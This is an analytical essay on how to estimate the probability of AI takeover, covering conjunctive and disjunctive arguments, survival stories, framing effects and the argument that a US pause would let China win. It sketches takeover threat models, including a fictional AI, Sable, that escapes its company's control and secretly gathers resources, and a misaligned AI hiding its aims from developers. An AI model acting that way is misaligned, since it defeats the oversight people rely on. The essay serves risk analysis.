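An estimate can be labelled conditional without taking the earlier steps into account, and the two alignment stages are the obvious place to check for this. Suppose there is a 75% chance that alignment is easy, in which case ordinary training and the sophisticated methods each have a 10% chance of failing, and a 25% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 90% chance of failing. Before either is tried, each has a 30% chance of failing, which matches Bentham's Bulldog's figures. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard, and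 the chance that the sophisticated methods also fail rises to 70%. Using 0.7 instead of 0.3 for that stage raises the total to about 6%.

These numbers are invented, and Bentham's Bulldog may have already made this adjustment. If so, he must think the sophisticated methods had well over a 70% chance of working before assuming that ordinary training fails. He could say whether he believes that.

The stages also depend on what Bentham's Bulldog meant by ordinary training. He called it RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour. Harms doubted that companies would use RLHF in any important way to make a superintelligence. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, objected that the term was obviously meant to cover the best normal alignment methods, and that 70% is reasonable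 if these seem to be working. Harms conceded that much of his section on this stage would fail on that reading. But if the second stage covers all the normal methods, the third applies only in futures where all of them have failed, and 70% looks optimistic for that stage.

Harms also lists disasters outside the five stages. People might use an obedient AI to commit some horrific act, which Bentham's Bulldog gave a separate 8% chance. This would be AI takeover only if the AI itself ended up in control. AI systems might also gradually outcompete people without a near miss to alert anyone, which would be a form of takeover that the stages don't handle well.

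Estimates like this one are easy to misuse in arguments about a pause. A government can't cite the 2.6% as a reason not to shut AIs down and ban them worldwide after a near miss, because the figure already includes a 60% chance that people will do that. If nobody would ever shut the AIs down, the same calculation gives 6.5%.

Multiplying can also overstate the risk, as in an example from Harms. Imagine someone who says that to survive the next hundred years with superintelligence, humanity must survive 2026, then 2027, and so on. He knows nothing in particular about 2093, so he gives it a modest-sounding 99% chance of survival, and does the same for every other year. He ends up with a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. He has overlooked that a world that has lived safely with superintelligence until 2092 has probably learned how to do it.

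### Counting routes to takeover

A disjunctive argument concludes that an outcome is likely because any of several routes leads to it. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) uses one to argue that the chance of ruin within our lifetimes is greater than 90%. He argues that for humanity to survive, it has to solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisations building the AI have to manage it safely, and somebody needs a strategy for using it that prevents others from destroying the world. Failure at any of these could be enough to cause ruin.

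The conjunction rule also applies to survival. If survival requires A, B and C, the failure of any one of them is enough for ruin. Someone who doubts takeover stories because they have many steps should therefore also count the steps in the story where everything goes well.

The arithmetic can be dramatic. If there are five independent routes to takeover and each has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

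1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

But suppose all five routes require AI to become capable of overpowering human institutions, and that this has a 20% chance. Takeover by these routes then can't be more than 20% likely, however many there are. No route can be more likely than something it requires, so the 30% figures can only be right as conditional probabilities. If each route has a 30% chance once AI is that capable, the total is 0.2 × 83%, or about 17%.

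The errors are those of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. People who dislike extreme numbers will hesitate to give a far-fetched route 0.1%, and if they write 10% instead, twenty such routes combine to give an 88% chance of takeover. They may also forget to lower their estimates for the other routes when one fails. If an AI tries to take over by hacking and fails, for example, this is some evidence that people are better at defending themselves than we thought.

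Soares has considered this objection and accepts that the things that need to go right are correlated, mainly because they depend on how competent humanity is. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances. How much higher depends on how sure he is about that competence. With six independent hurdles and a 50% chance of clearing each, the chance of clearing them all is 1.6%. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that humanity is competent and clears each hurdle with 90% probability, and an 80% chance that it is not and clears each with 40% probability. The chance of clearing any one hurdle is still 50%, but the chance of clearing all six is now 11%.

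That makes survival seven times as likely, although ruin only falls from 98% to 89%. A person with Soares's low opinion of humanity can therefore accept the correlation and stay very pessimistic. But the length of his list has little effect on the estimate. Most of the remaining chance of survival comes from the 20% chance of competence, so evidence about how well governments and companies handle dangerous technology matters more than a seventh hurdle would.

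Carlsmith raised a different problem with arguments of this kind. Soares's 2021 comments included an example in which humanity needs three things to reach 2070 alive. Carlsmith replied that humanity doesn't strictly need all three, since even a research community that wasn't very competent might solve alignment if it turned out to be pretty easy. Stories of survival, like stories of takeover, can include steps that aren't necessary.

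To avoid counting the same future twice, we can divide the possibilities into branches that can't happen together. *We made a map of the Doom Debate* describes a tree of this kind, built in a 2026 project that Sean Herrington led at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. Futures with one dominant AI, for example, are on a separate branch from futures with many. Each branch has a probability of happening and a probability of doom if it does. Multiplying the two for each branch and adding up the results gives the total probability of doom.

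An earlier post in the series, *We made a map of the doom debate*, explains that the tool also calculates how much the total changes when a user adjusts each number. Readers can do the same by hand for Carlsmith's estimate. Raising his third premise from 40% to 50% adds about 1.3 percentage points to the total, whereas raising his sixth from 95% to 100% adds less than 0.3. Someone trying to improve on his estimate would therefore do better to spend far more time on the third premise, which concerns alignment, than on the sixth, which concerns whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

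### Survival stories

Most estimates start from doom and ask what it would require. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival. They are philosophers, and they divide the ways that humanity could survive AI into four stories:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
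- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, which may be weighted, and stopping at the first heads, which saves humanity. They work out the result for several imaginary people, giving each story a probability of holding if the earlier ones have failed.

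| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper mistakenly says this about their chances of survival, where the optimist's is only about three times as high.)

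Cappelen and colleagues raise problems for each story. Companies are putting huge amounts of talent and money into overcoming any technical barrier. A ban would need worldwide agreement, even though each country would gain by continuing AI development. People and AIs may come into conflict over resources and human attempts to control AI, and oversight of ever more powerful AI would have to be almost perfect. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the strong optimist is overconfident and that the risk is at least 5%. To avoid that conclusion, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must also be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work if neither plateau happens.

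That is a useful challenge to anyone who dismisses takeover stories as speculation, because confident sceptics rely on stories too. But the outcome Cappelen and colleagues consider differs slightly from AI takeover. They count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as destruction, but not AI having political control while people remain largely free in their personal lives. They also consider the next few thousand years, so a five-year ban would not be a cultural plateau. Harms says that MIRI's greatest hope is a global ban that gives alignment research time to catch up, and such a ban would help mainly by making the alignment story more likely.

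An estimate that starts from survival is still open to the multiple-stage fallacy. The probability of destruction is the product of the chances that each survival story fails, so each added story makes it smaller. Eight survival stories, each given a 50% chance, would put the risk at 0.4%. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate has this form, and it came out lower than the moderate optimist's. The failures can also share a cause. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that an AI in conflict with humanity would be harder to oversee, so the chance that oversight fails should be higher once alignment has failed.

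Carlsmith's total is too low if he missed a route to catastrophe, while Cappelen and colleagues' total is too high if they missed a way to survive. The philosopher Leonard Dung therefore proposes using arguments for doom to get a lower bound and survival stories to get an upper bound. He thinks Cappelen and colleagues missed one way to survive, in which there are many superhuman AIs, some or all of them misaligned, but none can take control because the others would stop it.

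In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree to add this as a fifth story and accept that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They argue that if you estimate the chance of a friend missing your party from the obvious reasons, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, leaving out the other reasons will rarely change the estimate much. The comparison is weak because we know from experience why people miss parties, and we have no experience of a civilisation surviving superintelligence. If the fifth story has a 30% chance of coming true when the others fail, the pessimist's 66% falls to 46%, and the moderate optimist's 6% falls to about 4%.

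Dung's bounds are also only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. Someone who gives each of Carlsmith's premises 90% gets a "lower bound" of 53%. If the same person also agrees with the moderate optimist, she gets an "upper bound" of 6%. These can't both be right if they refer to the same outcome, and Dung recommends looking for such conflicts.

### Predicting the ending without the path

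Yudkowsky and Soares avoid multiplying steps in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by arguing that we can be confident about how the development of superintelligence would end without knowing how it would get there. Harms notes that they call the title's claim "an easy call" but don't say the same about whether humanity will build superintelligence soon. The title's claim is conditional, so someone who gives it an 80% chance of being true, and superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving this century, should give this route to extinction a 40% chance.

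We can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it, because nearly all the possible sequences of steps end the same way, even though each one is unlikely. An ice cube dropped into a glass of hot water will melt, though nobody can say where each molecule of the water will go. Likewise, an amateur who plays a grandmaster at chess can be sure that he will lose, though he can't predict the moves.

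We know this about ice from well-tested physics, and about grandmasters from thousands of games. We have nothing comparable for superintelligence, so the prediction has to rest on three premises: the AI has aims that conflict with human survival, it is able to overpower humanity, and nothing else, including other AIs, stops it in time. If their probabilities are 95%, 95% and 90%, each given the ones before, the predicted ending has an 81% chance. If they are 60%, 80% and 80%, it has a 38% chance. A prediction that leaves out the path doesn't have to specify companies, dates or weapons, but it still depends on all three premises.

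The comparison with chess mainly supports the second premise, but doesn't fully establish it. Chess players start with equal pieces, but a decent club player could expect to beat a grandmaster who began without his queen and both rooks. People start in control of the armies, the power stations and the data centres, and the question is how large an advantage in intelligence would make up for that. The comparison doesn't support the first premise, because we already know that a grandmaster wants to win.

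The book does describe one path in detail. A fictional company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable, which escapes the company's control, secretly gathers resources and eventually causes human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration and don't expect events to follow it. Its proper role is to show that the ending is possible. A reader who had assumed that software without a body could never harm anyone may learn from the story how it could. She should then raise her probability for the second premise, but not for the first, because Yudkowsky and Soares assume that Sable is misaligned.

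If a biologist shows that part of Sable's plan wouldn't work, she has blocked only one path to takeover, and the prediction doesn't depend on it. To weaken the prediction, she would need an obstacle that blocks most paths, such as a reason why AI could never get reliable control of physical resources. But if flaws in Sable's plan don't count against Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, a reader finding the plan convincing shouldn't count for much in favour of the thesis. Even Harms, who shares their pessimism, thinks that a non-expert who becomes as pessimistic as they are from reading this one short book has made a mistake.

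### Checking an estimate from both sides

Calculating the probability of takeover in two ways, and trusting neither result until they agree, catches most of these errors. The first calculation multiplies the probabilities of the steps that takeover needs, then adds the probability of routes that skip a step. The second multiplies the probabilities that each way of keeping control fails. Both must use the same outcome and date, and each probability must be conditional on everything before it in its own list.

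Suppose a reader thinks that takeover by 2070 needs five steps:

1. AI becomes capable enough.
2. It is misaligned.
3. It hides this from its developers.
4. They give it a great deal of power.
5. It defeats all attempts to stop it.

She gives each step 60%, which comes to 8%, and can think of no other routes worth adding.

She then starts from the ways a takeover could be avoided. She gives a 30% chance that AI won't be capable enough by 2070, a 50% chance that alignment works if it is, and a 40% chance that people contain a misaligned AI. The chance that none of these happens is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21%.

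Her two answers differ by a factor of more than two, so she compares them piece by piece. The first two steps have nearly the same combined probability in both, 36% in one and 35% in the other. The difference comes from the last three steps, which together amount to a failure to contain a misaligned AI. She gave that failure a probability of 22% when she split it into three steps and 60% when she considered it whole.

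She may have forgotten that an AI able to hide its aims is also more likely to gain power and resist being stopped, which would make the 22% too low. Or the 60% may be too high because she overlooked some of the points at which people could step in and gave containment only a 40% chance. If she lowers the 60% to 40%, both sides come to about 14%.

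## How a framing can change beliefs and stakes together

A probability of takeover isn't enough to decide whether a country should pause AI development, because a pause would also change the chances of other outcomes. In particular, a rival that carried on might build the most powerful AI first and use it to dominate everyone else. The invented probabilities below are for a country that either continues or pauses alone.

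| Choice | AI takeover | A rival dominates | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Pause alone | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Let a good outcome be worth 100, takeover 0, and dominance by a rival r. To find her own r, a person can imagine exchanging certain rival dominance for a gamble between a good outcome and takeover. If she would only just accept the gamble when it gave her a 40% chance of the good outcome, her r is 40. The expected values are:

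- continuing: 0.7 × 100 + 0.1 × r = 70 + 0.1r
- pausing: 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × r = 60 + 0.3r

Pausing is better only if r is more than 50. The break-even point is halfway because the pause raises the chance of rival dominance by 20 percentage points, with 10 coming from takeover and 10 from the good outcome.

Suppose Anna accepts the probabilities in the table and her r is 60. Continuing is worth 76 to her and pausing 78, so she favours a pause. Ben accepts the same probabilities, but he expects life under the rival to be much worse, so his r is 20. Continuing is worth 72 to him and pausing 66, so he favours continuing. Better forecasts of takeover wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the forecast.

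Carl's r is 60, like Anna's, but he thinks pausing alone would give the rival a 40% chance of dominance and leave only a 50% chance of a good outcome. Pausing is then worth 74 to him, and continuing is still worth 76. Anna and Carl can investigate questions such as how far behind the rival is together.

Anna's r can also change while her opinion of the rival stays the same, because r depends on the distance between the other two outcomes. If she comes to think that a good outcome is twice as far above takeover as she had believed, her r falls from 60 to 30, and she should favour continuing. If she instead comes to think that takeover is so much worse that the distance doubles, her r rises to 80. A speech about cured diseases or human extinction can therefore change how she ranks a pause, even if it never mentions the rival.

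### How good news can make a technology seem safer

A framing describes a choice in a way that stresses some outcomes and sets what people compare them with. It often changes entries in the table that it gives people no evidence about, which wouldn't happen if people were perfectly careful.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, asked more than 200 students in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Depending on the group, all three texts described the risks as high, the risks as low, the benefits as high, or the benefits as low. The low-risk text on nuclear power described its safety record and the federal regulators at every plant, but did not mention the benefits of nuclear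 power. After students read it, their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of the benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

Finucane and colleagues attribute this to an affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their overall good or bad feeling about it. In another experiment, they gave some students only about five seconds to rate each of 23 activities and technologies, and let others take as long as they liked. In both groups, students who thought something was riskier tended to think it was less beneficial, but the relationship was stronger under time pressure, with an average correlation of −0.37 compared with −0.12 without it. This is what we would expect if people rely more on feeling when they have little time to think.

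In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment on texts with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They replicated most of the original result.

| What the text argued | Rating the text left alone | Average change in that rating |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
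| Benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

The last row is the exception because people who read that a technology had few benefits didn't rate it as riskier, as they should have if feelings alone explained the results. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feelings cause the effect. Some people may understand "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good".

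Applying this to takeover is also difficult because a rating of how "risky" something is can cover both how likely harm is and how bad it would be. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether people changed their credences or their stakes, but the results give us good reason to look for both changes. Suppose Anna hears a speech about the medicines that AI might discover, and lowers her probability of takeover under continuing from 20% to 15%, with the other 5 points going to a good outcome. Continuing is now worth 81 to her, compared with 78 for pausing. If the speech also makes the good outcome seem more valuable, her r falls too, which further strengthens the case for continuing. She may think that two separate considerations favour continuing, when both came from the same pleasant feeling.

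### Lives saved and lives lost

The affect experiments left people to judge the risks for themselves. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) stated the probabilities to test whether wording can change a choice when they are fixed. They asked students to imagine an unusual Asian disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option.

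Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second gave a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although 400 deaths out of 600 is the same result as 200 lives saved.

Tversky and Kahneman explain that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life adds less to the felt gain or loss as the total grows. "Saved" leads people to compare the outcome with everyone dying, while "die" leads them to compare it with nobody dying. As a rough illustration, suppose the felt size of a gain or loss is the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people then feels like a gain of 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 feels like a gain of 8.2, so people prefer the certain option. Losing 400 feels like a loss of 20, while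 a two-thirds chance of losing 600 feels like a loss of 16.3, so people prefer the gamble.

The table for a pause also has more than one accurate description. A pause would halve the chance of takeover, from 20% to 10%, but it would also triple the chance that a rival dominates and cut the chance of a good outcome from 70% to 60%. A politician who calls AI a race makes the country's current lead the reference point, so a pause looks like a loss. Someone who calls AI development Russian roulette makes it look like a needless gamble with lives that are safe for now.

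People who feel they are losing may take risks they would otherwise refuse. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of someone who has lost $140 at the racetrack and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot in the last race. If he compares the outcomes with what he has now, he could gain $140 or lose $10. If he compares them with what he had that morning, he could break even or end the day down $150, which makes the bet more tempting. Bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day. A government that believes it is falling behind may accept a greater risk of takeover for the same reason.

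Another of their examples matches the takeover column exactly. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people about a hypothetical vaccine that would cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found it less attractive when told it worked in half of cases than when told it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains. An advocate could likewise describe a pause as halving the risk of takeover or as closing off one of two equally likely routes to it. The second description would probably win more support, even though the remaining risk is 10% either way.

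### When the probability drops out

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when an outcome arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it is and give too little attention to how likely it is. His clearest evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2006; first published in 2001). Rottenstreich and Hsee asked some people how much they would pay to avoid an experiment that might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others how much they would pay to avoid one that might cost them $20. The chance of the bad outcome was 1%, 99% or 100%. It strongly affected what people would pay to avoid losing the $20, but had much less effect on what they would pay to avoid the shock.

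Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011) describes a later experiment in which Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser asked law students what they would pay to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. Students who read only the question would pay about $60 on average, and those who also read how gruesome cancer can be would pay $210. This is weaker evidence of probability neglect than it looks, because it makes sense to pay more to avoid something after learning that it is worse than you thought. The students also chose their answers from a list on which the smallest amount above zero was $25, and paying even that much implies that avoiding one certain case of cancer is worth $25 million.

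People can also neglect probabilities without strong emotion. Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. He thinks people tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" instead of asking how likely the harm is.

Either label would distort the choice about a pause. If Anna feels that a world with a pause is still unsafe, and so puts the chance of takeover at 20% with or without one, pausing is worth only 50 + 0.3r. It then beats continuing only if r is above 100, which would make rival dominance better than a good outcome. If she feels that a pause makes the world safe, and puts the chance of takeover at zero, pausing is worth 70 + 0.3r and wins whenever r is above 0. Fear of takeover can therefore push her in either direction. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities,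 Neglected Probabilities*, think that people facing a fearsome risk often exaggerate the benefits of preventing it, which would make the second mistake more likely.

Sunstein makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign probabilities at all. In those cases, he thinks people might do well to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Some people would say AI takeover is such a case, but the rule doesn't help here, because takeover is possible under both options. If takeover is the worst outcome, the worst cases are equally bad, and choosing between the options requires at least a rough idea of which one makes takeover more likely.

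### Framings as information

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that responding to wording isn't always a mistake, contrary to how we have treated it so far. Two descriptions can be logically equivalent, meaning that one is true whenever the other is, and still give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random.

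In one experiment, participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and then described the results. When black came up three times, 83% of participants described the result in terms of black if one side of the die was black, compared with 36% if five sides were. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected.

A listener can learn from this. Suppose she knows the die has either one black side or five, and thinks these equally likely. If she hears "black came up three times out of six", the probability that it has only one black side rises to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If she hears "white came up three times out of six", it falls to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. Both reports describe the same results, but she should still take the difference in wording into account.

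This is a good defence of many everyday responses to framing. A doctor who mentions a treatment's death rate may be hinting that it is unusually high. The defence less clearly excuses the students who read about the Asian disease. In Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality*, 81% of people who preferred the certain option described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble, so the wording is some evidence of the speaker's preference. But they say they don't know whether this explains the students' choices. The students had been told to treat the figures as exact, so the speaker's preference could tell them about the speaker's values but not much about the disease.

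There is also a dispute about whether the two wordings give the same figures. Yeo argues in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures* that survival and mortality wordings can imply different upper or lower limits. If a student takes "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the certain option sounds better to her in the first version. A different choice in the second version would then reflect a change in her beliefs rather than her values.

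People can also notice what a framing implies and reject it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math", which literally describe equality but make boys the standard. In two experiments with 1,593 people, those who were better at inferring such implications were generally more likely to be swayed by them. In the first experiment, though, among participants who named these sentences as an influence on their judgment, 51% said that boys were naturally more skilled when boys were the standard, and 29% did when girls were. Among everyone else, the figures were 77% and 35%. This doesn't prove that noticing the sentences protected people, because those who noticed them may have differed in other ways.

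The strength of a framing of the pause as evidence depends on who chose it and why. Suppose an official with access to intelligence would stress the rival in 80% of speeches if the rival were close behind and in 40% if it were not. After hearing such a speech, a listener who started with 50% credence that the rival was close behind should raise it to 67%. A lobbyist whose clients would lose money in a pause might stress the rival in 90% of speeches either way. If the listener heard the lobbyist's speech instead, her credence should stay at 50%, however good the speech was.

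### Finding the entry that changed

Anna can find out how a speech's framing has affected her by writing down all six probabilities and her r before and after she hears it. Suppose that after a speech about the rival, she thinks a lone pause would give the rival a 35% chance of dominance, up from 30%, and leave a 55% chance of a good outcome. Her r has also fallen from 60 to 50. She can then work out the effect of each change separately.

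| What she changes | Value of continuing | Value of pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76 | 78 |
| Only the probabilities after a pause | 76 | 76 |
| Only r | 75 | 75 |
| Both | 75 | 72.5 |

Either change alone would leave her undecided, but together they make her favour continuing, so she needs a reason for each. The reason for changing the probabilities should be a fact about the race, such as a new estimate of how many advanced chips the rival has. Such a fact is no reason to lower r, because it doesn't make life under the rival any worse.

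A lower r could come from a change in Anna's values or in her beliefs. "A rival dominates" covers many futures. Perhaps she originally thought the rival was equally likely to rule mildly, which she values at 80, or harshly, which she values at 40, for an average of 60. If the speech convinces her that harsh rule is three times as likely as mild rule, the average falls to 50, though she values each kind of rule exactly as before. She should then ask what evidence the speech gave her about how the rival would govern. If it only described harsh rule in more detail, she has no reason to think harsh rule more likely.

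If she can't find a belief that explains the fall in r, she can repeat the gamble question in different words. She might first ask for the lowest chance of a good outcome at which she would gamble rather than accept rival dominance for certain, and later ask for the highest chance of takeover she would accept to escape rival dominance. An r of 60 means answering 60% to the first question and 40% to the second. If her answers don't add up to 100%, her r depends at least partly on the wording, and she should try both values of r in the table before relying on the result.

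Pollsters would need to ask the same separate questions. PoliSciData's *Why Survey Vignettes Mislead* warns that people who learn one fact about an imaginary scenario often revise their beliefs about the rest of it. If a pollster tests a message about the rival and asks only whether people support a pause, the pollster can't tell whether the message changed their view of the rival's chances, of life under the rival, or of takeover. Anna should check the takeover column too, even though the speech never mentioned takeover. If her figure for continuing has fallen from 20% to 15% and she can't say what she learned about AI, she should return it to 20%.

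## The argument that a pause would let China win

Many people who worry about AI takeover, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still oppose an American pause because they expect China to keep developing AI. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage.

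He calls his plan "pacing". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, so it is a slowdown rather than a pause. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could gain this time by acting together, without giving up America's lead.

Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. In December he added that American companies should pause only as part of a global move that includes China, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try".

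The strongest version of the argument against a pause by the United States alone is that Chinese developers are close behind American ones and nothing obliges them to stop when the Americans do. On this view, a pause long enough to make AI much safer would also be long enough for them to take the lead. Because AI now speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one. The Chinese government would then have the most powerful technology in history and an existing surveillance system in which to use it, and might never lose power. The pause also wouldn't remove the danger of an AI takeover, because a Chinese model could escape control just as an American one could.

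### Which numbers the argument changes

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. This warning is about how bad a Chinese victory would be, and gives no reason to think that a pause would cause one.

In the decision table for a lone pause, it therefore belongs in r, the value of a future in which the rival dominates. If Chinese dominance is as bad as AI takeover, r is 0, and continuing is worth 70 while pausing is worth 60. If life under Chinese dominance would be only somewhat worse than a good outcome, r might be 80. With the same probabilities, continuing is then worth 78 and pausing 84.

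Bessent doesn't seem to mean his remark literally. Taken literally, it would imply something stronger than r = 0, because if nothing else mattered, a country should accept any increase in the risk of AI takeover to make a Chinese victory slightly less likely. But when an interviewer asked him about AI executives who warn that they could lose control of their models, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down" (Brown 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

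President Trump's version depends instead on the probability of AI takeover. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that, the day after Amodei's September essay came out, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that people were warning of "things that won't happen". If AI takeover is one of those things, its probability is zero whether or not America pauses. A pause would then have a downside and no benefit, however bad Chinese dominance would be, as long as it would be worse than a good outcome.

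In his November essay, Amodei also opposes a pause because he thinks AI will bring great benefits and people can build it safely. Both reasons affect how bad Chinese dominance has to be before continuing is the better choice, though neither is about China. The table below uses invented numbers to show the size of the effect. It assumes that any reduction in the probability of takeover adds equally to the probability of a good outcome. Continuing is better for anyone whose r is below the break-even figure.

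| Change to the original numbers | Value of continuing | Value of pausing alone | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 + 0.1r | 60 + 0.3r | 50 |
| A pause delays the benefits, so a good outcome after it is worth 95 | 70 + 0.1r | 57 + 0.3r | 65 |
| Takeover risk is 12% without a pause and 6% with one | 78 + 0.1r | 64 + 0.3r | 70 |
| Takeover is impossible | 90 + 0.1r | 70 + 0.3r | 100 |

Anna, whose r is 60, favoured a pause on the original numbers. Either of Amodei's other reasons would change her mind, even if she learned nothing new about China. Anyone who finds his case persuasive should check which part persuaded them, because evidence about Chinese chips has no bearing on whether Anthropic can align its models.

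Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This can be consistent with fearing that China will build superintelligence first. If nobody can control a superintelligence, China can't use one to dominate anybody, and nobody gains by building it first.

### The steps to Chinese dominance

People who criticise takeover stories for having too many steps should count the steps here too:

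1. China is racing to build superintelligence.
2. It overtakes the United States during a pause.
3. It can control what it builds.
4. This gives it lasting dominance.

If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before it, all four together have a 24% chance.

The 24% is only a lower bound on the probability that China dominates after a pause, for the same reason that the probability of one takeover story is only a lower bound on the probability of takeover. China might dominate without racing for superintelligence, for example by using weaker AI in its factories and armed forces faster than anyone else. The 30% in the original table leaves about six percentage points for such routes.

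China could also overtake the US without a pause, so a pause isn't responsible for the whole 24%. Suppose the chance of that is 20%, and the other three steps stay at 70% each. The probability of Chinese dominance by this route is then about 7% without a pause, so a pause adds 17 percentage points. Evidence that China is racing, or that a lead would last, raises both figures.

Multiplying the steps as if they were independent can also make this danger look too small, because two of them share a cause. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, China is more likely to overtake a country that has stopped, and its lead is more likely to last. Suppose there is an even chance of a large speed-up, and that each of these steps has a 90% chance with it and a 50% chance without it. Each still has a 70% chance on average, but the chance of all four steps happening rises from 24% to 26%. The correction is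 small here because there are only four steps and none of them is very unlikely.

#### Whether China is racing

Beijing has shown little interest in slowing down. In September, its Foreign Ministry pushed back on American companies' calls for a slowdown and warned against "fear-mongering", as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. But a government can refuse to slow down without aiming for superintelligence. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that it is the United States that tends to define the competition as a race to AGI.

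The Chinese Communist Party also has reasons for caution. According to Brown, China's spy chief warned in September that others could use AI for "cognitive" warfare against the government. Amodei thinks the most realistic future is a global slowdown in which China limits its AI development because of the threat to the Party, while democracies constrain China through export controls and better security. If he is right, China is less likely to overtake during a pause than the argument requires. But a government might censor chatbots while developing military AI as fast as it can.

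The argument also depends on how likely China is to win if America pauses, but all the evidence comes from a world in which America is racing. The Trump administration cites the race with China as its reason for rejecting a slowdown. If Chinese leaders think about America in the same way, they would feel less urgency once America stopped. They might equally see a pause as their best chance to win. China's behavior while America is ahead and accelerating is weak evidence about which response is more likely.

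#### Whether China would overtake

David Sacks, as Trump's adviser on AI, estimated that China was perhaps three to six months behind. The Council on Foreign Relations, which quotes him, adds that nobody can be certain what that means or whether it is true. Bessent described Chinese models as "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones, a figure that can't easily be converted into months.

Suppose the American lead is six months, meaning that Chinese developers are where the Americans were six months ago. If the Americans stop and the Chinese progress as fast as the Americans had been, the Chinese will catch up in six months. At half that pace, they will take a year. Some of China's progress may come from copying American methods, in which case it would slow as China ran out of methods to copy.

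On these numbers, America could therefore pause alone fairly safely for six weeks but not for two years. This is the strongest part of the case against pausing alone, because even the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer than America's lead. People who think alignment is harder than he does would want a longer pause, and if America took it alone, it would be even more likely to lose its lead.

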